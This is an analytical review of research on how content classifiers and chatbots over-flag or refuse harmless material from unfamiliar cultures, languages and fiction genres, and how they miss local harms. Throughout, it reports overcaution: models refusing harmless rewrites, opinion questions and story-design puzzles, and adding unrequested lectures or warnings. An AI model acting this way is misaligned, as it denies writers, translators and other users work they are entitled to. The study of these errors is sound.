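*DITING* (2025), a benchmark for translating Chinese web novels, lists idioms, dropped pronouns and tense among the form's difficulties. Mistranslating any of these can make a harmless passage look worse. Xianxia characters constantly tell opponents that they are "courting death", meaning they are asking for trouble. A clumsy translation such as "you want to die" reads like a conversation about suicide. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator may have to work out who gave the poison pill and who swallowed it. Chinese verbs also have no tense endings, so a massacre that happened three centuries ago can be mistranslated as a plan for one.

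Even a perfect translation loses meaning if the filter receives only a small piece of the story. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of AI-written Chinese fiction, lists *Versatile Mage*, the novel with the fire spirit, at 7.08 million words, so a 3,000-word chapter is about 0.04% of it. Some guardrails judge even smaller pieces. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that checks a chatbot's reply sentence by sentence as the chatbot produces it. If the hero slaughters his family in one sentence and wakes from a demon's illusion in the next, the guardrail has to judge the slaughter before the chatbot has written the awakening.

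Poor understanding can also make a filter too lenient. When Sabadin and colleagues tested three guardrails on Hindi written in Latin letters, all three flagged fewer harmless statements and missed more hateful ones than in any other language.

### Low thresholds

Suppose a classifier gives a passage a probability *p* of breaking the rules, a wrongful block costs the company *W*, and a missed violation costs it *M*. Blocking the passage costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *M*. Blocking therefore costs less when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes cost the same, and 1% if a missed violation costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block.

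At such a low threshold, small errors in the score can change whether a text passes. A harmless chapter of an English romance might score 0.2% and pass, while an equally harmless danmei chapter scores 2% and fails, even though the classifier rates both as almost certainly harmless. The translator's lost afternoon counts in *W* only if the company also loses something, such as a subscription.

Arnett and colleagues, by contrast, set lenient thresholds because historical text is scarce, and wrongly removing it hurt their project almost as much as missing toxic text did.

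Real scores also don't fully fit the formula's assumptions. Yin and colleagues found that the probability a guardrail assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to how severe the harm was, so a company can't rely on the score to tell a grave risk from a trivial one. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English on average, and argued that a seemingly neutral threshold turns such a gap into discrimination.

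One of Sabadin and colleagues' results complicates the idea that unfamiliarity leads to over-flagging. They ran a toxicity classifier on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, using the same threshold for eleven languages. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which fits the idea because Portuguese was not among the classifier's listed training languages. But Dutch and Polish were not listed either, and the classifier flagged harmless statements in those two languages less often than in any of the other nine. Unfamiliarity makes scores less reliable, but the errors can go in either direction.

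### What a higher false positive rate does

In an invented example, a classifier screens 10,000 passages from a familiar genre and 10,000 from an unfamiliar one. In each genre, 100 passages (1%) break the rules, and the classifier catches 90 of them. The only difference is the false positive rate, which is 2% for the familiar genre and 8% for the unfamiliar one, so the classifier wrongly flags 198 passages in the familiar genre and 792 in the unfamiliar one.

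Each genre has 9,900 harmless passages, of which the classifier wrongly flags 198 in the familiar genre and 792 in the unfamiliar one. It also correctly flags 90 violations in each, so about 31% of flags are correct in the familiar genre (90 of 288) and about 10% in the unfamiliar one (90 of 882). Most flags are wrong even in the familiar genre because violations are so rare. A moderator reviewing the unfamiliar genre would have to clear about nine harmless passages for every real violation, and might well start approving or rejecting flagged passages by habit.

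### Could the flags be correct?

The main counter-argument is that some genres contain more material that breaks the rules, which is very likely true of fiction as a whole. Sexually explicit conversations made up 27% of the WildChat fiction that Gupta and colleagues studied and, by subtraction, about 1.5% of everything else. Those labels did not come from a safety filter. People also use fictional framing to disguise harmful requests, and *GLiGuard* lists this among the main sources of missed harm. A filter therefore cannot treat a request as harmless just because it is labelled "fiction".

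A genre would also attract more flags if more of its passages broke the rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the passages in a third genre break the rules, and that the classifier still catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless passages. It would flag 640 of 10,000 passages, more than twice as many as in the familiar genre, and about 70% of those flags would be correct. Writers in that genre would complain more, but the classifier would be no more likely to flag their harmless work than anyone else's.

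A higher share of explicit stories in a genre could also explain part of a higher false positive rate. If half the stories with a certain tag are explicit, it is reasonable for a classifier to score an ambiguous excerpt higher, but it will then misjudge more of the clean stories. Sap and colleagues faced this problem when they compared how often classifiers flagged unlabelled tweets. They assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that checking this would take deep knowledge of each community's norms.

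But a higher rate of violations in a genre can't explain why a model stops refusing a harmless request when one word is replaced with a synonym, or why annotators judge the same tweet differently once they know its dialect. It also doesn't justify blocking a harmless chapter. Separating bias from real differences between genres requires testing the system on passages that readers who know the genre have already judged harmless.

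## Do text classifiers over-flag some cultures and miss the harms that locals see?

Text classifiers make both mistakes, sometimes within the same model. The evidence that they miss local harms is more consistent than the evidence that they flag text from some parts of the world too often.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked for over-flagging in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. They ran seven systems on the sentences that mention a gender, a nationality or a person whose gender and birthplace they could look up. Four were filters of the kind developers use to clean training text: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The other three were guardrails of similar size: Meta's Llama-Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard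 and MD-Judge, which comes from academic research.

The guardrails agreed with the sexual-word list more than with any other filter. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each scored about 0.50, and Llama-Guard scored 0.25. This doesn't prove that the guardrails react to single words, since a sentence containing a sexual word is often about sex. But some of the flagged sentences are harmless. One, apparently from music criticism, describes how audiences of the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure. Another describes a drag queen character as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged both sentences, but the audit's human annotators would have kept them.

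### Flag rates by region and gender

In the audit, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central America or people from there, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the sexual-word list and the three guardrails flagged for each region.

| Region mentioned | Sexual-word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
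| Central America | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 76.2 | 44.4 | 19.0 | 74.6 |
| Caribbean | 70.9 | 31.7 | 39.5 | 56.2 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 70.0 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 |
| Northern America | 64.7 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 61.5 |
| Northern Europe | 49.2 | 11.5 | 28.9 | 41.3 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Southern Asia | 43.4 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
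| Western Asia | 34.6 | 7.5 | 24.7 | 38.7 |

The researchers calculated these rates only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not from all sentences about a region, and this can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention region A, and 10 of them contain a sexual word. Another 1,000 mention region B, of which 10 contain a sexual word and 10 others contain a slur. A filter that reacts only to sexual content flags 10 sentences in each region, or 1%. By the audit's method, however, its flag rate is 100% for region A and 50% for region B.

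Something like this probably explains much of the table. Guardrails flagged a region's sentences more often when more of them contained a sexual word. Ranking the ten regions by the sexual-word list gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Qwen3Guard's flags (rank correlation about 0.93). The audit therefore can't show how often a guardrail would flag an ordinary sentence about Guatemala.

The Central American figures may also come from a small number of pages. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many sentences or documents each region has, only that every region in the table has at least 50 sentences. The slur list flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, which requires a sample of about 400 or more, but hundreds of sentences could still be copies of a few advertisements. Nearly all the Central American sentences contained a sexual word, while the general toxicity classifier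 flagged only 8.1% of them, compared with 29.0% for Western Europe. Escort or pornography listings that spammers had posted repeatedly would produce this pattern. The confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so they would not reveal any repetition.

The results for Eastern Asia are the most relevant to web novels and anime. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7% of sentences about the region, significantly more than for other regions, even though a Chinese company built it. Llama-Guard flagged 51.8% according to the audit's table, about twice the baseline, although the audit's text describes the rate as close to normal. Both figures have the selection problem described above. All three guardrails flagged sentences about Southern and Western Asia less often than sentences about Northern America, so the results don't divide into Western and non-Western regions.

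The guardrails also flagged sentences about women more often than those about men (30.1% against 19.4% for Llama-Guard), and sentences about transgender people more often than those about others (38.1% against 21.5%). Vocabulary could again account for most of the difference. The sexual-word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about others, so Llama-Guard flagged roughly half as many as the list did in both groups. According to the audit's text, all three guardrails flagged sentences about non-binary people more often than those about men, but in its table two of the three flagged them less often.

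### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics undergraduates interning with the research team read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

Guardrail flags are probably wrong less than nine times out of ten, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. A sentence that one system flags and six pass is more likely to be harmless than one that all seven flag. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions, and they were deciding what to remove from training text, not what a chatbot should help with. For example, they would have kept an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad because one of them thought that removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. All three guardrails had flagged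 it, and a company that bans the promotion of sexual services would consider the flags correct.

Other flags look like mistakes. Qwen3Guard labelled a sentence about how people scrape a wart to examine it "controversial", under unethical acts. The audit counted that label as unsafe, which raised Qwen3Guard's flagging rates. The audit shows that guardrails flag harmless sentences, including some about art and medicine, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they do so or which regions are most affected.

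### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Two of the same guardrails, Llama-Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also miss harmful material. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested them alongside general models and commercial moderation services, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For the first of the benchmark's three parts, translators adapted prompts and replies from existing English safety tests. For the second, people from seven countries wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics. Prompts in the third ask a model to encourage things that people in each country should not do, or to explain how to do them. Four annotators judged each prompt and reply in this third part, partly by whether it was appropriate for people living in that country.

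The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked harmful items above harmless ones, without setting a threshold for flagging. Switching a prompt from English to a Southeast Asian language lowered the score by about 5 to 6 points on average. Local subject matter alone did little to lower scores. Llama-Guard 3 scored 93.9 on the general English prompts and 97.3 on English prompts about local topics, so references to a festival or a local politician did not worsen its ranking when the writer's intention was clear.

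Scores for prompts were about 36 points lower on the third part than on the first, even in English, and Llama-Guard 3's score dropped to 56.7. The errors therefore came less from the language than from taboos that the prompts didn't explain. If fiction works the same way, a classifier will have less difficulty with Chinese names and mountain sects than with a passage whose meaning depends on an unstated convention.

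Some of that drop comes from the scoring method. A system that guesses at random gets a score equal to the percentage of harmful items, so scores fall when harmful items are rarer. In the third part, the researchers counted prompts as safe when the annotators had no clear majority, which made harmful prompts rarer. For replies, they counted the unclear ones as harmful, and the drop was still large, at 21 points.

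*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found a weaker form of the same pattern. In its English-only test, average error rates were highest for politics and government (6.5%) and for culture and religion (6.3%).

Artists would not want a filter to catch every "harm" that classifiers miss in these tests. Tasawong and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. A classifier that enforced every local taboo would score better on such a benchmark but also block more satire.

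### Scenes that look ordinary to outsiders

In India, hanging a garland of shoes around someone's neck can be a caste insult, but a foreigner might mistake it for part of a festival. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for image generators based on scenes like this from six world regions, plus 2,648 prompts whose harm is obvious anywhere. An AI model rated the harm in each prompt from 0 to 10 twice, once when told to act as an expert on the region and given a paragraph about its history and norms, and once without cultural context.

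The model's scores for the culture-specific prompts averaged 7.74 with the context and 6.92 without it, a gap of 0.82 points. The gap was practically zero (−0.02) for the obvious prompts, so the expert role did not simply make the model harsher. The knowledge itself seems to have mattered. When the researchers gave the East Asia expert a paragraph about Europe instead, its average for East Asian prompts fell from 7.67 to 7.16, lower than the 7.45 it gave with no regional knowledge.

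The gap was almost the same for Western regions (0.85) and Eastern ones (0.87). Among individual regions, North America had the largest gap (1.25) and Europe the smallest (0.55). Jang and colleagues suggest that the model already recognised Europe's well-documented far-right symbols but not North America's more obscure codes. The size of the gap therefore depended more on how widely known the symbols were than on whether they were Western.

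Readers can infer little about everyday prompts from the size of the gap. The researchers kept only scenes that looked ordinary to outsiders and that a native speaker confirmed as harmful, which made some gap almost certain. The ratings also came from an AI model playing a role, and real people from each region might rate the scenes differently. The main model, Qwen3.5-27B, is of moderate size but fairly recent. Seven of eight other models also showed a larger gap for culture-specific East Asian prompts than for obvious ones. With GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in that check, cultural context raised ratings by 0.58 points for the culture-specific prompts and 0.25 for the obvious ones, so part of the increase came from the model rating prompts more harshly in general.

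Lack of context can also raise harm ratings. When Jang and colleagues applied their method to an older safety benchmark, the judge without context gave requests for health advice an average harm score of 6.8. Judges with context for North America, South Asia and East Asia gave the same requests scores between 3.2 and 4.1.

### Memes and Somali requests

Few studies report both errors for real cultural material. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did so for memes made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Mexican Spanish. They asked seven general-purpose models that read images and text whether each meme was hateful, and compared the answers with the original datasets' labels.

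Models did not consistently flag harmless non-English memes more often than harmless English ones. With instructions in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless English memes, but only 4% of the Arabic, 6% of the Bengali and 12% of the Spanish ones. It was lenient in general, missing half of the hateful Arabic memes and 70% of the Bengali ones. Its false positive rate for German was 63%, but the German rates for several models are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they are based on about eight harmless memes. Each dataset also has its own definition of hate, so comparisons between languages are rough.

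GPT-4o mini behaved quite differently on the Arabic memes, and small changes to the instructions had large effects, each reducing one kind of error but increasing the other. With English instructions, it wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless memes and missed 14% of the hateful ones. With Arabic instructions, it wrongly flagged 57% and missed 7%. When the researchers added one labelled example of each kind of meme to the Arabic instructions, it wrongly flagged 10% and missed 36%.

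Wang and colleagues also translated the captions and found that every model did best with the original language. In one Arabic meme, someone in a lovers' quarrel makes a complaint that Google Translate renders as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would take this as comic exaggeration, but a model that read the English version classified it as hate speech. Translation also made some hateful Bengali memes look harmless, because their sarcasm was lost in English. Translators of web novels face both risks if a platform translates chapters into English before checking them.

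A model's grasp of the language matters even more when that grasp is weak. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) sent the same 100 harmful requests to four small, freely downloadable models in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the English requests but only 7 of the Somali ones. The low refusal count is less alarming than it sounds, because the model complied with only 12 of the Somali requests. Its other 81 replies were in the wrong language, off topic or incoherent, and a model that can barely write Somali is of little use to a Somali speaker who wants to cause harm.

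Another of the four, Aya-23-8B, refused 5 of the 100 harmful Somali requests and 17 of a separate set of 50 harmless ones. It was therefore more likely to refuse a harmless request than a harmful one, and making it stricter or more lenient overall would not fix this. Its developers do not list Somali among the 23 languages it supports, so this is an extreme case. Dahir, who translated the Somali requests and hand-labelled all the replies to the harmless ones, calls for a second annotator.

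The Somali gap is a poor guide to what users of leading chatbots would experience in widely spoken languages such as Chinese or Japanese. The four models in the Somali test date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also small models, from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an exercise in which people rated the models' replies, found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English.

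### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

A company that read only the Common Crawl audit might raise its guardrail's threshold to block fewer harmless sentences. If it read only the Southeast Asian results, it might lower the threshold instead. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama-Guard 3 best balanced catching harm and avoiding wrong flags at a threshold of about 0.1, not the usual 0.5. Either change would reduce one type of error but increase the other.

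When a guardrail scores a harmful text lower than a harmless one, every threshold gets at least one of the two wrong. Suppose it gives a harmless xianxia scene about refining poison pills a score of 0.6, and a passage that incites hatred through a local code word a score of 0.2. A threshold above 0.6 lets both through, and one below 0.2 blocks both. A threshold in between is worse, because it blocks the pill scene and lets the incitement through.

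A standard measure of how common such pairs are is AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.59 means that 41% of pairs are in the wrong order. The classifier's false positive rate and the share of harmful items it misses must therefore add up to at least 41 percentage points, wherever the company sets the threshold.

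Sabadin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on Arabic statements. In their setup, the guardrail wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless statements and missed 63.4% of the hateful ones. They deliberately made the test hard by using harmless statements that resembled hate speech and hateful ones that contained no slurs or swearing. Guardrails like this one are also built for a different task, checking requests to chatbots. But individual native speakers did far better on the same statements, with an accuracy of 86% averaged across the two kinds. None of the five systems in the study kept both error rates below 20% in any of the eleven languages.

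Their simplest system, a word list, shows the trade-off most clearly. It wrongly flagged 52.7% of the harmless English statements and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. When the researchers put very common words back on the list, it missed fewer hateful statements (45.7%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (70.2%). In Arabic, the list matched few words, so it wrongly flagged only 4.3% of harmless statements but missed every hateful one. In Hindi written in Latin letters, it matched nothing, so it flagged no harmless statements and missed every hateful one. A company that published only false positive rates could therefore have claimed that it treated these Hindi speakers best.

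Separate thresholds for different groups can help when a classifier ranks texts correctly within each group but scores one group higher than another. If it gives all danmei chapters higher scores than English romances, for example, a higher threshold for danmei would remove the extra false positives without missing more violations. But such thresholds are hard to set. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary language tasks, such as working out what someone wants from a voice assistant. With a threshold chosen for English, the error rate was 0% in English and 11% in Albanian, the worst case. When the researchers set a threshold for each language from about 80 labelled examples, 17 of 51 languages still exceeded the permitted error rate. A platform with genre thresholds would also have to decide which genre each text belongs to.

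If the classifier ranks texts wrongly within a genre, its developers have to change what it learns. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers first trained it only on English. It missed many harmful prompts in other languages, so they added translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones. That version learned to treat non-Latin writing as a warning sign and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. To solve this, the developers balanced harmful and harmless examples in every language. For xianxia, developers would need to train on both harmless scenes and real drug recipes disguised as alchemy.

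## Do chatbots refuse culturally unfamiliar subjects more often?

Chatbots almost never refuse to discuss a controversial book. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had been formally challenged in American schools or libraries, according to American Library Association records. The other half, matched by period and genre, had no recorded challenges. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals. Challenged books accounted for 27 of the 30, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, gave 17 of those 27. DeepSeek-V3 refused most often, but it turned down only 10 of its 3,400 questions about challenged books.

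Replies about challenged books did use warning phrases such as "mature content" more often (44.6% of replies, compared with 33.3% for other books). The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user probably wanted many of these warnings. Five of the 17 prompts involve teenage readers, and in one of them a parent asks whether to let a 14-year-old read the book. The gap was largest (19 points) when the user asked for a library catalogue note on why people had challenged the book. An accurate note would often mention explicit sexual content, and the researchers' keyword search counted "explicit" as a warning. For a plain plot summary, the gap was 2.7 points.

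Yu and colleagues also argue that models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are, because 87.5% of replies about them mention sexual content and only about 65% of the books contain it. But the models exaggerated more for the other books, mentioning sexual content in 44.5% of replies when only about 5% of the books contain any. The two groups therefore differed less in the replies (43 points) than in the books themselves (60 points). Some mentions may also have been reassurances that a book contains no sex.

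A keyword search can miss refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how chatbots decline requests, found that GPT-4o used the same sentence in 72% of its 144 refusals that gave no reason. Newer models' refusals include explanations and vary more in wording, so a list of stock phrases catches them less reliably. Yu and colleagues checked a tenth of the replies by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 94% of the time, so they are unlikely to have missed many refusals.

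A more serious limit is that these books are controversial but well known. The challenged half includes *1984*, *Beloved* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which are among the most discussed novels in English. The models also worked from memory, and nobody gave them a chapter to work on or asked for a new scene. The results show that a chatbot will describe a novel about rape or racism, but they don't show whether it will translate one or help write one.

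### Opinions from the Middle East and North Africa

Chatbots refuse more often when asked for an opinion on a sensitive subject. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 of the questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, women's rights and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as chatbots do, refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

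Chatbots also refuse benign questions, which suggests that caution is not the only cause. For example, if a chatbot is asked to rate how important its family is and replies that it has no family, the reply counts as a refusal. The refusal counts are also too high. An AI model labelled the replies, and when three people checked 500 of those labelled as refusals, they found that 27% contained an answer, often a hedged guess. Correcting for this changed the main result only modestly. Averaged over all 26 models, including some without refusal training, the excess of refusals on sensitive questions fell from 7.3 points to 6.2.

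Zahraei and colleagues argue that models often refuse questions they could have answered well. Their evidence is the probability a model assigns to each word or digit that could begin its response. When a model refuses, most of the probability is on words that begin a refusal, but some is on the digits that would answer the question.

One survey statement says that university is more important for a boy than for a girl, and people rate it from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). For example, a model about to refuse might give "1" and "2" a probability of 1% each, "3" a probability of 6% and "4" a probability of 2%. Scaled up to total 100%, these become 10%, 10%, 60% and 20%, which imply an average answer of 2.9. The survey average in Jordan was 3.0. The researchers divide the error (0.1) by the width of the scale (3) and subtract the result from 1, so the implied answer would score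 about 0.97 out of 1.

On the sensitive questions, the answers that models held back scored 0.718 on average, slightly higher than the 0.690 for the answers they gave. When the researchers compared the two question by question, the gap was 0.025, which is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed one model's score on a question by 0.147 on average, so the method can't show what a model would have said about any particular subject. The gap disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, although a comparison of the full spread of answers still favoured the held-back ones. In most models, the held-back answers depended only weakly on which country the prompt named, so they may reflect a general idea of the region more than any knowledge of Jordan.

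The test included no European or American countries, so it can't show that models refuse more often because a culture is unfamiliar. The closest comparison is with a version of the questions that named no nationality. Averaged over all 26 models, the refusal rate for sensitive questions was 21.8% in that version, 24.1% when the model had to answer as someone from one of the countries, and 17.6% when it had to estimate how an average person there would respond. Across all 864 questions, however, a regression linked naming one of these countries to more refusals, so nationality may matter more for milder subjects.

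For the sensitive questions, the subject seems to matter much more. Instruction-tuned models refused 42% of the questions about gay and transgender people but 7% of those about racial and ethnic tolerance, although each figure is based on just three questions.

Training also affects how often a model refuses. Over three successive stages of training, the refusal rate of OLMo-3 32B, an openly developed model, rose from 9% to 19% and then to 36% on sensitive questions, while the answers it did give became slightly more accurate. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest gap, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 points more often than benign ones, so local specialisation doesn't guarantee a more permissive model. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones, and its answers to them were the most accurate of any model's.

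Asking the chatbot to answer in character is the version of this test closest to fiction, and it drew the most refusals in English. A novelist makes a similar request when asking a chatbot to have a pious grandfather in Amman say what he thinks of homosexuality.

### Hateful text that the user wants to change

Editors and translators usually supply the objectionable text themselves. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested a related situation in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave nine models hateful or offensive posts and asked them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning, so every refusal was a mistake. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These figures include replies that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so the share of requests that produced no rewrite was lower.

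The models refused posts about some groups more often than posts about others. Nationality came up 1.63 times as often among the refused posts as in the full collections, religion 1.49 times and political ideology 1.36 times, while gender came up only 0.81 times as often. At these rates, a model that refuses 10% of all posts would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender. Only about a fifth of the refused posts in the collection with the most refusals contained a swear word, so swearing was not the main trigger.

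These ratios don't prove bias against particular cultures. The refused posts were generally more toxic than the rest, and the researchers didn't compare groups at equal levels of toxicity. Attacks on nationality or religion may have been more vicious than posts containing a gendered insult. The nationality category also covers every country, so it includes insults to Americans as well as to Somalis.

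In a smaller test in other languages, refusal rates ranged from 0.44% for GPT-4o mini on Chinese posts to more than 40% for Gemma 2 on Spanish ones. Each language had its own collection of posts, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Im and colleagues suspect that the models refused so few Chinese posts because they failed to recognise them as hateful. A model that misses hatred is less likely to refuse someone who just wants a post rewritten, but it may also help someone who wants to spread hatred.

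### Languages and countries

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They sent provocative statements and questions to 15 models in 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies. For the models that run online, they used internet connections in 12 countries. They separated outright refusals from "soft moderation", which includes evasions, long disclaimers and ethical objections.

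These two measures rank the languages differently. German drew the most outright refusals (13.3%), about twice the English rate, even though it is familiar to the makers of these models. Zulu drew the most soft moderation (24.9%) and the most moderation overall, at 33.8%, compared with 27.6% for German and 22.4% for Portuguese, the lowest. The researchers used the same statements in every language, so differences in subject matter don't explain these gaps.

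Part of the Zulu figure may reflect the model's poor Zulu, because soft moderation includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification. A model that processes Zulu poorly might produce these without any safety training. The Somali test had a similar problem, since most of the non-refusals were unusable.

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge in nine languages, counted refusals separately from bad answers. GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended questions in English, 6 in Swahili and 8 in Zulu. This would fit the idea that unfamiliarity causes refusals, but the numbers are tiny and newer models didn't show the pattern. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 questions, o4-mini refused 1 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

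Bad answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Across ten models, most of them freely downloadable, about 10% of the English answers and 60% of the Zulu answers scored below 3 on a five-point scale. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the better-supported languages. A Zulu speaker using an older or smaller model is therefore more likely to get a poor answer than a refusal.

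Lipphardt and colleagues also report differences between countries, but these are harder to interpret than the differences between languages. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI and Google did not offer their models in Russia, so only three of the eight online models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). The mix of available models could explain the whole difference.

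For some local subjects, refusal rates depended heavily on which company made the model. DeepSeek's online model refused or evaded 41.4% of statements about religion in China, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o mini. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Its model was probably following Chinese restrictions on religious and political speech.

### Story prompts mistaken for hacking

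*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tests models on designing interactive stories, in which the audience influences the plot. Its tasks include writing dialogue, backstories, puzzles and complete games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the second-highest score, but a safety filter blocked four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and blocked them again when they were retried. Two of the prompts asked for puzzles, one for a set of rules and one for a plot that fits a given structure. Requests to invent codes and ways past obstacles may resemble requests for help with hacking, but that is only a guess. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

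The filter blocked four of the 44 prompts in the benchmark's original text tasks, or about 9%, which is a high rate for harmless requests. But four blocks are too few to estimate how often the filter would block a novelist's requests, and the researchers chose the prompts to cover many styles of design, not to match what writers typically ask for. Some refused prompts went through on a second attempt, and others went through after the researchers added that the content was fictitious.

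Some of the models' failures had nothing to do with safety. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did badly when asked to complete a half-finished design. One declined to explain a character's childhood fear of bananas because it couldn't identify the game and would have had to make up facts about it. The researchers fixed this by telling the models they were narrative designers inventing new content. Counting every unhelpful reply as a safety refusal would misclassify these cases.

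The benchmark gives only a hint about whether culture affects refusals. It includes requests for historical background for stories set in Sweden, Germany, Malta, Colombia, Ghana, Nigeria and Thailand, such as the main events of the 1990s for a gay man in Thailand. None of the refusals Koenitz and colleagues list concerned these prompts. The problems they describe with these prompts are factual errors and stereotypes. For example, a Thai reviewer found a false assumption that women in Thailand faced military conscription.

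### Why the refusal rates differ so much

Refusal rates differ mainly because the tasks differ. GPT-4o refused 1 of 6,800 questions about books. When asked to rewrite the posts in one collection, GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same year, refused or added a lecture for 11.8% of them. The table pairs each task with the closest request a writer or translator might make.

| Test | Request | Refused or blocked | Closest task in fiction |
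|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Questions about well-known books | 0.07% | Discussing a novel's plot or themes |
| *HealMed* | Medical questions | 0% to 0.44%, depending on the model | Researching a medical detail |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Opinions on sensitive subjects | 23.9% | Voicing a character's beliefs |
| Im and colleagues | Rewriting hateful posts | About 3% to 32%, including lectures | Editing a bigoted character's speech |
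| Lipphardt and colleagues | Responses to provocative statements | About 7% to 10%, depending on the AI judge | Answering a hostile character in a roleplay |
| Koenitz and colleagues | Story and game design | Four text prompts for Fable 5 | Plotting and worldbuilding |

The figures depend almost as much on which outcome is counted. In the tests by Lipphardt and colleagues, models refused outright in 8.5% of cases involving hate speech but used soft moderation in 52.5%. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that it strongly disagreed, which the researchers counted as soft moderation. Many people would call that a good answer, but the same habit would be a nuisance in a novel if every bigot's speech came with a rebuttal.

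Newer models generally refuse less often on the same task. GPT-5.4 refused fewer medical questions than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 showed no excess of refusals on sensitive survey questions. However, a filter on Fable 5, a 2026 model, still blocked harmless puzzles. Better training can reduce a model's own mistaken refusals, but it doesn't prevent errors by a separate filter that screens prompts. Companies add such filters as they begin to fear new kinds of misuse.

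The blocked story prompts are the most direct evidence about fiction, followed by the rewriting test and the survey questions that models had to answer in character. The book study found almost no refusals, which is reassuring for readers and critics but much less so for a translator with an explicit or violent chapter, who needs the model to produce the text. None of these tests measured whether a model softened a scene without saying so.

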